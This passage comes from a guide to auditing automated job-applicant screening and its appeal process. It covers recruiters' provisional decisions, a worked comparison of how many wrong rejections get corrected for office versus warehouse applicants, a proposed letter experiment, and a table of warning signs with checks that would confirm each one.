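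Recruiters should also record a provisional decision on the cases they do refer. Comparing those decisions with the final ones shows how many errors the recruiters would have made without help. The value of the specialist tier depends heavily on that number, as the earlier cost comparison showed. The company shouldn't penalise recruiters for wrong provisional decisions, because they would then stop referring difficult cases.

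### Comparing groups by their access to appeal

A system can correct most errors for one group and few for another, even if both groups win the same share of their appeals. Suppose half of the 1,000 rejected applicants in the audit wanted office jobs and half wanted warehouse jobs:

| | Office applicants | Warehouse applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 75 | 25 |
| Rejections overturned | 60 | 20 |
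| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Estimated wrong rejections that nobody appealed | 25 | 65 |
| Share of wrong rejections corrected | 71% | 24% |

The software wrongly rejected about 85 people in each group, so it appears to treat the groups equally, and the reviewers appear to as well. Most of the difference between the groups comes from who appealed. A company that looked for bias only in its software and its overturn rate would miss this difference. Estimates for small groups are rough, so the company may have to combine several months of audits.

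An experiment could show whether the appeal process itself discourages people from appealing. The company could send a random half of rejected warehouse applicants a letter that lists the facts the software relied on and gives a phone number for objections. The other half would get the usual letter. If the new letter leads to more justified reversals, the company should send it to everyone. If it leads only to more failed appeals, the obstacle is probably something else.

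### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the company should run the check before blaming a reviewer or replacing the software.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists almost never overturn a decision | They confirm by default, or lack the evidence or authority to disagree | Plant wrong rejections and see how many they correct |
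| Few people appeal, and most who do win | Many wrong decisions go unappealed | Review a random sample of unappealed decisions |
| Reversals jump when an outside review is the next step | The organisation gives in to avoid the outside reviewer | Have an independent specialist decide a sample of the reversed cases afresh |
| Most reversals depend on new documents | The organisation doesn't ask for the right evidence at the start | Add the question to the form for a random half of applicants and compare reversals |
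| Reported accuracy stays the same when the workload jumps | The auditors count only glaring errors | Give the same sample to an outside specialist who doesn't know the earlier scores |
| Specialists finish long files in seconds | They are signing decisions without reading the evidence | Compare the review log with records of which documents they opened |
| Specialists mostly correct obvious mistakes | Recruiters refer easy cases and keep the ones they don't understand | Compare provisional decisions on referred cases, and refer some kept cases at random |
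| Two specialists with similar cases have very different overturn rates | They apply different standards | Have both decide the same files without conferring |
| One group rarely appeals | Its members don't know how, or can't afford the time | Estimate the share of wrong decisions corrected in each group |
| The same reason for reversal recurs every month | Nobody has repaired the software or changed the rule | Rerun old applications with the fault corrected |
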